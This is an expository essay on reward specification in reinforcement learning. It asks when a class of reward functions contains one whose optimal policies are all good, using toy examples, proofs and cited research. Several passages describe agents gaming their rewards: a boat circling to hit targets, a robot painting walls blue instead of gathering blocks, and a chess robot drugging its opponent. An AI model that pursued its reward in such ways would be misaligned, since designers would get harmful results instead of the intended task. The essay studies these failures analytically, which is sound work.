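# Whether any reward function has an optimal policy that does good

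## Reward functions, optimal policies and observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error how to earn a high score. Researchers call the system an agent, and its environment is everything it interacts with. The agent may be a program that plays backgammon, a controller that sets the temperature of a vat of bacteria, or a robot. At every step it takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule that assigns these numbers is the reward function. The designer uses this function to specify what the agent should achieve, and the agent has to find out how to achieve it.

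Designers often choose reward functions badly, and one that looks sensible can favour behaviour that nobody wanted. A stronger claim is that in some situations no reward function the designer could have chosen would favour good behaviour. Judging this claim requires exact definitions of a few terms, and one small environment is enough to introduce them.

### A care robot with two rooms

A care robot works in two rooms, A and B, with one patient in each. At every step it can either "stay" in its current room or "go" to the other one. The robot starts in A, and its designer wants both patients to receive regular visits.

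A *state* describes the situation at one step fully enough that knowing earlier steps would not improve a prediction of later ones. The example has two states, "robot in A" and "robot in B". A *transition* consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. For every state and action, the environment fixes the probability of each possible next state. In the simplest version, "go" always works, so all these probabilities are 0 or 1. If the door sometimes stuck, "go" might succeed with probability 0.8 and leave the robot where it was with probability 0.2.

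A Markov decision process, the standard model in the field, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor (explained below). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the reward function from the rest, which it calls the "environment". The separation is useful here too, because the question is what happens when the designer tries different reward functions in a fixed environment.

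A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. With two states and two actions there are four policies without randomness:

- stay in A, stay in B;
- stay in A, go from B;
- go from A, stay in B;
- go from A, go from B.

The robot alternates between the rooms for ever under the last of these policies, as the designer intends. A policy may also use chance, for example by choosing "go" with probability one half.

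Suppose now that the reward function assigns 1 to every step the robot spends in A and 0 to every step in B. A robot that never leaves A collects 1 at every step without end, so the plain sum of its rewards is infinite and of little use for comparing policies. The usual remedy is a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 by which each later step's reward is multiplied again. The *total discounted reward* is then

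r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the starting step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. For the robot that stays in A, with γ = 0.9, this gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … There is a short way to add it up. Call the sum V. After the first step the robot faces the same future again, one step later, so V = 1 + 0.9V, and V = 10.

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0, only the present step matters. At γ = 0.9, a reward seven steps away counts a little less than half as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much, and staying in A is worth 100 instead of 10.

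When outcomes depend on chance, the total is averaged over every possible course of events, weighted by probability. This average is the *value* of the policy. With the sticking door and a reward of 1 in B only, the policy of trying to leave A and then staying in B has a value of about 8.78, compared with 9 if the door is reliable.

An *optimal policy* has a value at least as high as every other policy's. With a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, no policy can have a value above 10, because no step gives more than 1. Two of the four policies reach 10 when the robot starts in A. They differ only in what the robot would do in B, where it never goes. Abel and colleagues compare policies by their value from the starting state. Under a stricter definition, also common, an optimal policy must be best from every state, and only "stay in A, go from B" qualifies.

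Every reward function in a finite environment of this sort has at least one optimal policy, a known result that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) builds on. In the example, however, both optimal policies leave the patient in B alone for ever. Ties can also cause trouble, because a reward function can then permit good behaviour without ensuring it. If the designer assigns 1 to both rooms, every policy has a value of 10 and is therefore optimal, including the one that alternates and the one that never visits B.

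Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward number, such as 7, has meaning only through the preference among policies that it helps to express. In the two-room example, adding 5 to every reward raises the value of every policy by 50, and doubling every reward doubles every value, but neither change affects which policies are optimal.

### Occupancy

There is a second way to calculate a policy's value, and it is often the more convenient one for asking what a whole class of reward functions can do. It starts from the time the agent spends in each state. The *occupancy* of a state under a policy is the discounted share of time that the agent spends there:

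occupancy of s = (1 − γ) × (P₀(s) + γP₁(s) + γ²P₂(s) + …)

Here Pₜ(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) uses the same normalised form, but for transitions instead of states. Turner and colleagues leave the factor out, so their figures add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Policies rank the same under both conventions.

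A robot that alternates is in A at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. Its occupancy of A is 0.1 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …), or about 0.526, and its occupancy of B is the remaining 0.474. A's occupancy is larger because the robot visits A first and earlier steps have more weight.

For a reward that depends only on the state, the value follows directly. At each step, the expected reward is the probability of each state multiplied by that state's reward, summed over the states. Adding up the steps with their discounts, and collecting the terms that belong to the same state, gives

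value = 1/(1 − γ) × (sum over all states of occupancy × reward)

The table applies the formula, with γ = 0.9, to the three courses the robot can take from A without using chance or memory, for two reward functions.

| Behaviour from A | Occupancy of A | Occupancy of B | Value with rewards A = 1, B = 0 | Value with rewards A = 1, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Alternate | 0.526 | 0.474 | 5.26 | 14.74 |
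| Go to B and stay there | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 19 |

The two occupancy columns do not change when the designer changes the rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point in general terms, dividing the calculation of a policy's value into a part that does not involve the reward function and a part that is a weighted sum. The environment and the policy determine the occupancies, and the designer chooses only the weights, which can leave the designer with less freedom than one might expect. Alternating comes second under both reward functions in the table, and no choice of rewards for the two rooms makes it the only optimal behaviour. Turner and colleagues note the same limitation for a pair of states in their example.

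Occupancy also applies to agents with memory. For policies that depend on earlier steps, *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) defines it as an expected discounted number of visits, provided the memory resets at the start of each run.

### When the camera cannot tell the rooms apart

So far, the robot has known which room it is in. Suppose instead that its only sensor is a camera, and that rooms A and B have the same bed, curtains and light, so the camera image is identical in both. An *observation* is what the agent receives at each step. When the observation does not reveal the full state, the environment is *partially observable*.

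A policy that relies only on the current image must treat the two rooms alike, so it can only always stay, always go, or go with some fixed probability. Suppose the reward is 1 in B and 0 in A, and a nurse in B keeps the record, so the reward depends on the room even though the robot's camera does not show which room it is in. Starting from A, the best policy that uses only the current image is to go at every step, which has a value of about 4.74. If the robot has a memory and knows that it started in A, it can go once and then stay, which has a value of 9.

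Memory does not always help. If a coin toss decides the starting room and nobody tells the robot the result, its images and past actions are equally consistent with either room, however many it remembers. Whatever it does, the probability that it is in B remains one half at every step, so every policy has a value of 5 and is optimal.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) build this restriction into their model. The model has no states and instead uses *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions. The environment gives the probability of the next observation after each history, and the policy gives the probability of the next action. Abel and Ho say that whatever an agent wants in such a setting must take the form of steering its observable experience.

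The designer may observe things that the agent cannot. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between a reward that the agent could calculate from its own observations and one that an outside observer supplies from their own experience. The nurse's record is an example of the second kind. Which kind a designer can provide depends on the available sensors, staff and records.

### What a reward may depend on

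A *class* of reward functions is the set from which the designer can choose. It is usually described by the information the reward may depend on. Five cases cover most of the literature on the question.

- **The state.** The robot receives 1 in A and 0 in B.
- **The state and the action**, and sometimes the next state as well. The robot receives 1 in A and 2 in B, less 5 whenever it chooses "go".
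- **The current observation.** The robot receives 1 whenever the camera image shows a patient in bed.
- **The observation history**, i.e. all images so far, together with the robot's own actions. The robot receives 1 if the image shows a patient and no image in the previous five steps did.
- **The whole history**, including facts that the robot never observed. The robot receives 1 on entering a room whose patient has been alone for at least five steps.

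The second case needs a finer kind of occupancy, which records the share of time for each pair of state and action. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the relative frequency of each pair, discounted by how far in the future it occurs. Summing over the actions gives the occupancy of the states. If the robot goes from A to B and stays there, then at γ = 0.9 the pair "A, go" has a share of 0.1 and a reward of −4, and the pair "B, stay" has a share of 0.9 and a reward of 2. The weighted sum of the rewards is 1.4, which gives a value of 14. Staying in A has a value of 10, so going to B is better. At γ = 0.5, going to B has a value of −2 and staying in A has a value of 2, so the optimal policy never leaves A. Because the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, it is part of what the designer specifies.

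A *Markov reward* depends only on the current step, i.e. on the state, the action and the next state. Letting it depend on the next state adds little in any single environment, since the designer can replace the reward with its average over the possible next states. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that this replacement is valid for only one set of transition probabilities. If the door begins to stick, those probabilities change, and the two reward functions may no longer have the same expected value.

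Usage of the term "Markov" varies. Bowling and colleagues apply it to rewards that depend on the latest observation and action. In the example of the camera that cannot tell the rooms apart, such a reward uses far less information than one that depends on the room, which is also called "Markov".

Rewards on histories allow much more. Bowling and colleagues point out that if a designer's preferences over histories meet the standard consistency conditions of expected-utility theory, a suitable history-based reward always exists. The designer can score each history and make the reward for each step the resulting change in score. Calculating this reward may require a memory of everything that has happened, which a limited agent or observer may not have. Abel and colleagues consider only Markov rewards, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that learning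 a history-based reward may not be realistic. Markov rewards are also standard in the field.

One compromise is a reward machine, a device with a finite number of internal settings that change as events occur. The current setting determines which reward function applies, so the same transition can earn different rewards after different histories, as *Reward Machines* (2020) shows. Such a machine could record whether the robot has been in A during the last five steps, but it could not keep an unlimited count of the visits to each room. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, up to arbitrary functions of everything the agent ever does. They suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable to optimise in general.

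Some of these classes contain others. A reward on states is a special case of a reward on states and actions, which is a special case of a reward on whole histories. If no reward function in the larger class works, none in the smaller class does either, and any that works in the smaller class also belongs to the larger. Neither rewards on states nor rewards on observation histories contain the other class. The state may include facts that don't appear in any image, and the images may show an order of events that can't be recovered from the current state. A result about one class therefore has to be proved separately for the other.

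The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. Abel and colleagues describe this as a background assumption of the field. Asking whether a given class of reward functions contains one whose optimal policies are all good tests that assumption for one goal and one environment at a time.

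## A bad reward function versus no good reward function

When an agent maximises its reward and the result is bad, the usual explanation is that the designer chose the wrong reward function. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), use the older example of King Midas, whose wish turned his food and his daughter to gold.

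Midas could have made a better wish, and it is easy to think of a better reward for the boat. For example, with a discount factor below 1, a reward of 1 for completing the course and 0 at every other step would favour completing it early. *Misspecification* is choosing a reward function with a bad optimal policy when the class contains a better reward function.

Sometimes the class contains a good reward function, but the designer cannot find it or write it down. A designer who then settles for a bad one has also misspecified the reward, though more care would not have prevented this. The class may also contain no good reward function. The care robot's designer had this problem, because they wanted the robot to alternate between the rooms but could base the reward only on the room it was in.

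### Turner's comment of 2019

Alex Turner, first author on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, distinguished a bad reward function from the lack of a good one in a 2019 comment under his own post, *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*. The post is about reward functions that depend only on what an agent's camera currently shows. A reader asked whether the problem was that one rewarded image can correspond to several situations, some of them bad. Turner replied that the point was that "there might not exist a reward function whose optimal policy does good things", not that designers reward bad things.

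Turner's example was the class of reward functions that are weighted sums of the red, green and blue values in the camera image. He claimed that every function in this class, except the one that is zero everywhere, would lead AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, to disaster. He added that this differs from a situation in which a "human utility function" exists but is hard to specify.

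A human utility function would score whole courses of events by how good they are for people. It might be too complicated for anyone to write down, but a class of reward functions that included it would contain a good one. A designer who could only use weighted sums of colours as reward functions could have no good one to choose, even if they knew exactly what people want.

Turner gave no proof of the claim about AIXI in the comment, but the distinction does not need one. His later change of mind about what reward does in training does not affect the distinction either, though it led him to mark the copy of the post on his own site, *Against rewards over observations*, as no longer endorsed.

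### The existence claim

Whether a good reward function exists has no answer until one fixes four things:

- the class of reward functions, 𝓡;
- the environment, including the actions open to the agent and what it can observe;
- the discount factor, γ;
- the set of good policies, G.

Write Opt(R) for the set of policies that are optimal for the reward function R in this environment at this γ. The existence claim is then:

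there is an R in 𝓡 for which Opt(R) is not empty and every policy in Opt(R) belongs to G.

The condition that Opt(R) is not empty always holds in the finite environments discussed so far. In infinite environments, every policy may have a better one, so that none is optimal. Without the condition, a reward function with no optimal policy would count as good because it has no bad optimal policies.

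G is an input to the mathematics, and its contents depend on the designer's standards. If the designer of the care robot only wants it to visit room B at least once, a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A is enough at γ = 0.9, because every optimal policy then goes to B. But if the designer wants both patients to receive regular visits, no reward function that depends only on the room is enough.

The word "every" matters because a weaker wording would let useless reward functions qualify. Under a constant reward, such as 1 in both of the care robot's rooms, every policy is optimal, including any good ones. If the existence claim required only that *some* optimal policy be good, it would be true whenever 𝓡 contains a constant reward function and G contains at least one policy. Most classes in use do contain a constant. For example, a weighted sum is constant when all its weights are zero. *Towards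 Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. No behaviour can rule out a constant reward, because any behaviour is optimal under it.

In a technical restatement within his post, Turner asks for a reward function for which most optimal policies lead to desirable behaviour. This might satisfy a designer who expects chance to break ties between optimal policies. But "most" requires a way of measuring sets of policies, because there are infinitely many policies that use chance. A constant reward, which gives the agent no guidance, can also meet this standard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers settings in which random behaviour is harmless, such as that of an untrained humanoid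 robot that falls over and lies there. If "good" means harmless, most policies in such a setting are good, and under a constant reward every policy is optimal.

Elsewhere in the post, Turner uses a stricter condition and refers to reward functions whose *only* optimal policy is desirable. His comment doesn't settle which reading he means, but his exception for the zero function suggests the "some" reading. On that reading, the zero function would be a counterexample to his claim, so he has to exclude it. On the "every" reading, he wouldn't need the exception, because the zero function makes disastrous policies optimal too and so fails like the others.

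The existence claim requires every optimal policy to be good, so it is false if each good policy has a bad counterpart that earns exactly the same under every reward function in the class. This is so even if an agent would in practice be as likely to follow the good one. Suppose the care robot can scratch the walls and no reward function in the class depends on scratches. Then none of them ensures unscratched walls, though none encourages scratching. Denying the existence claim therefore means only that no reward function in the class *guarantees* good behaviour. Turner makes a much stronger claim about AIXI, that every reward function except zero leads to disaster.

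### Hubinger's definition of outer alignment

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger also gives a definition that depends on all optimal models. He calls an objective function *outer aligned* if all models that perform optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, are "intent aligned". A model is intent aligned if optimally pursuing the objective that its behaviour reveals would involve no actions that people would judge to be bad. Hubinger explains in a footnote that, in reinforcement learning, performing optimally means following the optimal policy in the Markov decision process that the model actually experiences. He confirmed in a comment that this includes deployment as well as training.

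Outer alignment is thus a property of one objective in one environment. The existence claim is about a class of objectives, and is nearly the claim that at least one of them is outer aligned. The standard of goodness differs, because Hubinger's definition concerns what a model is trying to do, whereas policies belong to G because of what they actually do.

Hubinger classifies training a model to maximise paperclips as an outer alignment problem. This classification does not depend on whether a better objective was available, and a failure of outer alignment can have any of the three causes. The Alignment Forum's *Outer Alignment* entry treats the term as another name for the reward misspecification problem, which is the problem of specifying a reward function that captures human preferences. This description presupposes that there is such a function for the designer to specify.

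The discussion under Hubinger's post shows how demanding "all" can be. Hubinger required optimal answers only on the inputs that a model receives. A commenter objected that a model could always do this by memorising the answers, since the set of inputs is finite. If such a model never counts as intent aligned, no objective is outer aligned. Another commenter pointed out that the agent's abilities matter. A weak robot built to win at chess plays good moves, while a stronger one with the same objective might drug its opponent's tea. In the terms used here, the two robots have different sets of policies to choose from, so the existence claim can be true for the weak one and false for the strong one.

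### Blue blocks and blue paint

The researcher Rohin Shah gave an example in his Alignment Newsletter summary of Turner's post. A designer wants a robot to collect all the blue blocks in a room and rewards it for having blue in view. This may work well if the robot can only pick up and move blocks, but it will not if the robot also has a brush and blue paint, because it could then paint things blue instead of collecting blocks.

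This example uses invented numbers to check the existence claim. Suppose the robot can gather the blocks (which is good), paint the room, or idle. Blue fills a constant 0.6 of its view while it gathers and 0.1 while it idles. Painting takes ten steps, during which the robot sees no blue, and afterwards it sees only blue. With γ = 0.99, the discounted average for painting is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9.

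The designer can choose only a weight w, so the reward at each step is w times the share of blue in view. The discounted averages of the reward are then 0.6w for gathering, 0.9w for painting and 0.1w for idling. Painting is best if w is positive, idling is best if w is negative, and all three tie if w is zero. Adding a constant to the reward changes all three averages by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Gathering is never the only optimum, because 0.6 lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the class contains no good reward function.

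The designer could add a sensor that detects open paint. Its average reading would be 1 for painting and 0 for gathering or idling. The designer could then choose two weights, one for blue and one for paint.

| Behaviour | Average blue | Average paint | Reward with weights (1, 0) | Reward with weights (1, −0.2) | Reward with weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the blocks | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
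| Paint the room | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Idle | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With weights (1, −1), gathering is the only optimal behaviour, so the existence claim is now true. The weights (1, 0) produce the same rewards as before and the robot still paints the room, but this is now ordinary misspecification, because the designer could have penalised paint and did not. A designer who chooses (1, −0.2) does penalise paint but still gets a painted room, because with a weight of 1 on blue the penalty has to exceed 0.3. Good weights are not hard to find here, since a direction picked at random in the plane of the two weights would have about a one in five chance of success.

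The other parameters can change the answer too. If the designer takes away the paint, the robot can only gather or idle, and gathering is optimal with any positive weight on blue. If the robot is less farsighted, with γ = 0.9, the delay before the walls are blue reduces painting's average to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and gathering is again optimal with any positive weight.

Allowing a wider class of reward functions is of limited help. A designer who is not restricted to weights could give a reward of 1 whenever about 60 per cent of the view is blue and 0 otherwise, which favours gathering over the other two behaviours. But a real robot could earn that reward by painting until about 60 per cent of its view was blue.

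### Good reward functions that are hard to write down

Besides using paint, a robot might turn its view blue with a coloured lamp or a film over its lens. Suppose there are forty such tricks, each has its own sensor, and a large enough penalty on each sensor makes gathering optimal. Then a good reward function exists, but a designer with an independent 95 per cent chance of remembering each trick has about a 13 per cent chance of remembering all forty.

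Marklund and colleagues study this difficulty in general. In their model a true reward function r* assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every outcome, and an outcome can be a whole course of future observations. The agent knows how its environment works and maximises a proxy, which the designer has built from limited information about r*. The class contains all functions from outcomes to numbers, including r* itself, so the trouble cannot be that the class is too small. What matters is how many bits of information about r* the proxy must carry if the agent's performance is to stay above a safety threshold V. Their lower bound is

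bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is a measure of attainability. For each outcome, one takes the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, and averages this over the environments the agent might be in. The largest of these averages is p. D compares the threshold V with a figure q, which is roughly the performance to expect from an agent that maximises a reward unrelated to r*:

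D = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))

When q is close to zero, D grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach that outcome, so the proxy must also identify many safe alternatives.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the inputs. With V = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, D is about 2.3 and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list of alternatives might run to millions or billions. These estimates are informal and do not come from the theorem.

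The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. But someone who objects to one blackout will object to the next. A second theorem therefore allows the outcomes to fall into known groups of equal value. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group, and a broad group may be very easy to reach. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement remains prohibitive, but their argument relies on a special case in which the environment is deterministic and all outcomes within a group are equally attainable. It seems unlikely that all outcomes in a broad group would be equally attainable.

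They conclude that "virtually any" objective that depends only on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. The word "virtually" allows for safe objectives, which exist in their model but are rare. They also say that a designer can typically patch a reward function after discovering a particular failure, but there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

A good reward function can also be hard to find because people give misleading information about it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a small example in which an algorithm learns the reward from comparisons between transitions, and the comparisons also reflect what each state leads to. The paper uses the average reward per step instead of a discounted total. The example has three states, with rewards of 0, −1 and a large number M. The agent can reach the large reward only by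 passing through the state with reward −1, and it then returns to the start. The first move succeeds with probability ε.

Take ε = 0.5 and M = 10. The best policy keeps moving through the states and earns an average of 2.25 per step. The learned reward matches each state's long-run value, up to a constant, rather than the reward received there. If the constant is set so that the first state gets 0, the second gets 4.5 and the third 7.75. An agent that maximises the learned reward stays in the second state for ever, because 4.5 per step is more than the 3.06 it would average by moving on. Its true reward there is −1 per step. This happens even though the class contains the correct reward function. A larger sample would not help, because the theorem concerns the best possible fit to such comparisons.

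### What a designer can do in each case

A designer can fix plain misspecification by taking more care. They can work out what the optimal policy would do, notice the painted walls and raise the penalty on paint.

If a good reward function exists but is hard to write down, the designer needs better ways to find out what people want. In the example with three states, the designer could ask people to judge a state apart from what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues propose that the agent keep learning about the designer's preferences while it acts, for instance by asking about outcomes it is unsure of, so that the designer doesn't have to provide all the information at the start.

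Neither care nor elicitation helps if the class contains no good reward function. The designer of the block-gathering robot may know perfectly well that painting is bad and still be unable to express it as a weight on blue. Something other than the choice within the class has to change:

- The class: the designer can add a paint sensor. Shah also mentions rewards that depend on histories or on the agent's internal reasoning.
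- The environment: the designer can lock the paint away.
- The agent: the designer can make it less farsighted, or limit how hard it optimises.

These changes have drawbacks. A robot without paint cannot repaint a wall when somebody wants it to, and a short-sighted robot will neglect any task whose benefits take a long time to arrive.

A designer may not know which of the three problems they have. If a hundred reward functions have failed, the designer may have been careless, a good reward function may exist but be hard to find, or the class may contain none. For the single weight on blue, checking three cases is enough to determine whether a good reward function exists. In a larger class, the designer needs either to find one that works or to prove that none does.

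## When a good reward function exists, and how to tell when none does

One working example proves that a suitable reward function exists. If the reward can depend on both the state and the action, a simple rule produces such a function for almost any behaviour a designer might want. Narrower classes of reward function need a test for whether they contain one, which for many classes means checking whether one list of numbers is a weighted average of others.

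### Paying for the right action

Suppose the designer has in mind a policy π that always picks the same action in a given state. The designer assigns a reward of 0 to each step where the agent takes the action π would take, and −1 to every other step. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use this rule in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* to prove that every policy is optimal under some reward function.

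No step gives a reward above 0, so no policy has a value above 0. An agent that follows π receives 0 at every step, which makes π optimal. A first departure from π at step t reduces the discounted return by γᵗ, and the agent cannot recover the loss later because no reward is positive. Any policy with some chance of departing from π therefore has a value below 0 and is not optimal.

The designer of the care robot wants it to visit both patients regularly, so it should choose "go" in both rooms. The designer therefore sets the reward to 0 for going and −1 for staying. With γ = 0.9, alternating between the rooms has a value of 0, moving to B and staying there has a value of −9, and never leaving A has a value of −10. Rewards on actions can thus produce the regular visits that rewards on the rooms alone could not.

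Skalse and colleagues add that a deterministic policy becomes the *only* optimal one. If we compare policies by their value from the starting state, that policy still ties with any policy that differs from it only in states neither reaches. Bowling and colleagues discuss two such policies, which have equal value under every Markov reward. These ties don't matter to the designer as long as "good" depends only on what the robot actually does.

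Policies that use chance are a real exception. Suppose the designer wants unannounced inspections, so the robot should toss a coin at every step to decide whether to stay or go. Both actions belong to this policy, so both receive 0, and a robot that never leaves A is also optimal. A different Markov reward would not help. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a Markov reward fixes a set of best actions in each state, and that the optimal policies are exactly those that choose from these sets. So whenever tossing a coin between two actions is optimal, always taking either one is optimal too. The paper gives the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing all three with equal probability the unique optimal policy. Rewards on whole histories have the same limitation, because even if they favoured sequences of moves that look random, the robot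 could follow one such sequence fixed in advance.

These two results settle the existence claim for rewards on states and actions, at least in a finite environment that the agent fully observes. The claim is true exactly when some good policy is deterministic. If there is one, the designer can reward its actions. If there is none, every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, which takes one of the best actions in each state, and that policy is bad.

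### When the agent cannot see everything

An agent with limited sensors must base its actions on its observation history. The rule still holds if the reward can depend on that history and the current action. The designer picks a policy that assigns one action to each history, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other. The same proof works because each history can be treated as a state, and the proof doesn't depend on the number of states. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) also mentions treating histories as states to cover partial observability.

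Suppose the robot's camera shows the same image in both rooms, and a coin toss decides where it starts. A designer who wants it to change rooms at every fifth step can reward "go" at those steps and "stay" at all others. This works even though the robot never learns which room it is in. But if the designer wants it to stay with the patient in B, no reward function will help. The robot cannot tell whether it is in B, so no policy it could follow does what the designer wants. In this case the existence claim is false for every class of reward functions, and the remedy is a better sensor.

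In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) give an older argument for the same conclusion, starting from good histories instead of good actions. They let H be the set of histories that show aligned behaviour. Their reward function rewards the agent every few steps if its history so far belongs to H. They conclude that if H is not empty, every optimal policy stays within H with probability 1.

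This conclusion requires a policy that is certain to stay within H, not just a non-empty H. Suppose the care robot's door sticks one time in five, and H consists of the histories in which the robot has never spent two steps in a row in the same room. Such histories exist, but no policy can guarantee one. Once the door sticks, on average at the fifth attempt, the history is permanently outside H. The robot can then get no more reward, so every action is optimal, including staying put. The designer can fix this by defining H as the histories in which the robot always *tried* to change rooms. A reward on actions avoids the problem because it depends on what the agent chooses, not on whether the door opens.

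### What the designer has to know already

Rewarding the right action may look like a trick, because a designer who can write down the right action for every situation hardly needs an agent that works out what to do.

Armstrong and Mindermann use almost the same reward function in an argument about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Their function gives 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for all others. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes something. On this measure the reward function is about as complex as π, because a short addition turns a program for π into a program for the reward. They also observe that an agent that maximizes only the immediate reward would follow π exactly. Planning ahead, the usual reason for using reinforcement learning, therefore adds nothing.

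Useful reward functions are normally much shorter than the policies they lead to. A reward of 1 for winning at Go takes one line to write, although nobody could write down a policy that plays as well as the best programs. Leike and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A reward function that favoured only moves on a designer's list would have penalised that move.

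The rule is therefore of little use as a method, but it is enough to answer the claim that no reward function leads to good behaviour. Anyone who makes that claim has to name what prevents it. For example, the reward cannot depend on the action, or good behaviour requires randomness or knowledge that the agent lacks.

The version with good histories requires less of the designer, who only has to recognise good behaviour when it occurs. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, and they propose learning the reward function from such evaluations. They acknowledge that the existence proof does not guarantee success in practice. The learned reward model must have enough capacity to represent the right function, learn it from a realistic amount of data, and generalise correctly to new situations. The trained agent's behaviour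 must also come close enough to H.

### A test for narrower classes

Designers often cannot reward actions directly, or know too little to do so. They may have a few sensors and be free to decide only how much each reading should count. The reward at each step is then

reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

where φ₁ to φₖ are the readings, usually called *features*, and w₁ to wₖ are weights of any size and sign. Such a class is *linear* in its features. Rewards on states form a linear class, with one feature per state that is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. The class of all rewards on the current camera image is linear too, with one feature for each possible image.

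For a policy π, let μ(π) be the list of its expected total discounted features. Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the value:

value of π = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + wₖμₖ(π)

With rewards on states, μ(π) is the list of the policy's occupancies, each divided by 1 − γ.

Suppose the agent can choose among finitely many policies, of which at least one is good and at least one is bad. The test is then as follows:

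no reward function in the class has only good optimal policies exactly when, for every good policy g, μ(g) is a weighted average of the lists μ(b) of bad policies b.

The weights in the average are at least 0 and add up to 1, and they may differ for each good policy. In the simplest case, a good policy has the same features as one bad policy, which then has all the weight. The derivation here uses only standard facts about convex sets.

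**If every good policy is an average, no reward function works.** Let μ(g) = λ₁μ(b₁) + λ₂μ(b₂) + …, where b₁, b₂ and so on are bad. Multiplying both sides by the designer's weights gives

value of g = λ₁ × (value of b₁) + λ₂ × (value of b₂) + …

An average cannot exceed the largest number averaged, so one of these bad policies must have a value at least as high as g's. This is also true when g is the best good policy, so some bad policy is always among the optimal ones, whatever weights the designer chooses.

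**If some good policy's list is not a weighted average of the bad policies' lists, a reward function works.** Let g be such a policy, and let C be the set of all weighted averages of the bad policies' lists. With two features, C is like the area inside a rubber band stretched around nails, one for each bad policy, and μ(g) lies outside the band. Let p be the point of C nearest to μ(g). The designer can then use the weights w = μ(g) − p.

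No point q of C can score higher than p with these weights. If one did, moving slightly from p towards q would give a point of C closer to μ(g) than p is, which contradicts the choice of p. The good policy g scores higher than p by the square of the distance between μ(g) and p, so it has a higher value than every bad policy. An optimal policy exists because there are finitely many policies. Every optimal policy does at least as well as g, so every optimal policy is good.

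The second half of the proof also supplies a reward function, so a designer who runs the test successfully need not search for one. Deciding whether μ(g) is an average of given lists is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. The difficulty is the number of policies, since two actions and 30 states give more than a billion deterministic policies.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves a similar test for when a reward function and a threshold exist such that every good policy reaches the threshold and every bad one falls short. They exist exactly when no average of the good policies' occupancies equals an average of the bad ones'. The existence claim is weaker, because it only requires one good policy to beat all the bad ones. Suppose the designer wants the care robot to settle in one room, no matter which, so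 alternating is bad. A reward of 1 in A makes staying there optimal, so the existence claim is true for rewards on rooms. But no reward on rooms gives both ways of settling a higher value than alternating.

The test also extends to policies that use chance. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the state-action occupancies of all policies in a finite environment are exactly the weighted averages of those of the finitely many policies without chance. A policy that uses chance therefore never earns more reward than the best policy without it. If the test rules out a good reward function for the policies without chance, allowing chance will not create one. If the test passes, the designer still has to check that no random mixture of tied optimal policies is bad.

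Some classes allow only certain weights, such as positive ones. A negative result still holds for them, but a positive one may not, because the class may exclude the weights that work.

### The two rooms again

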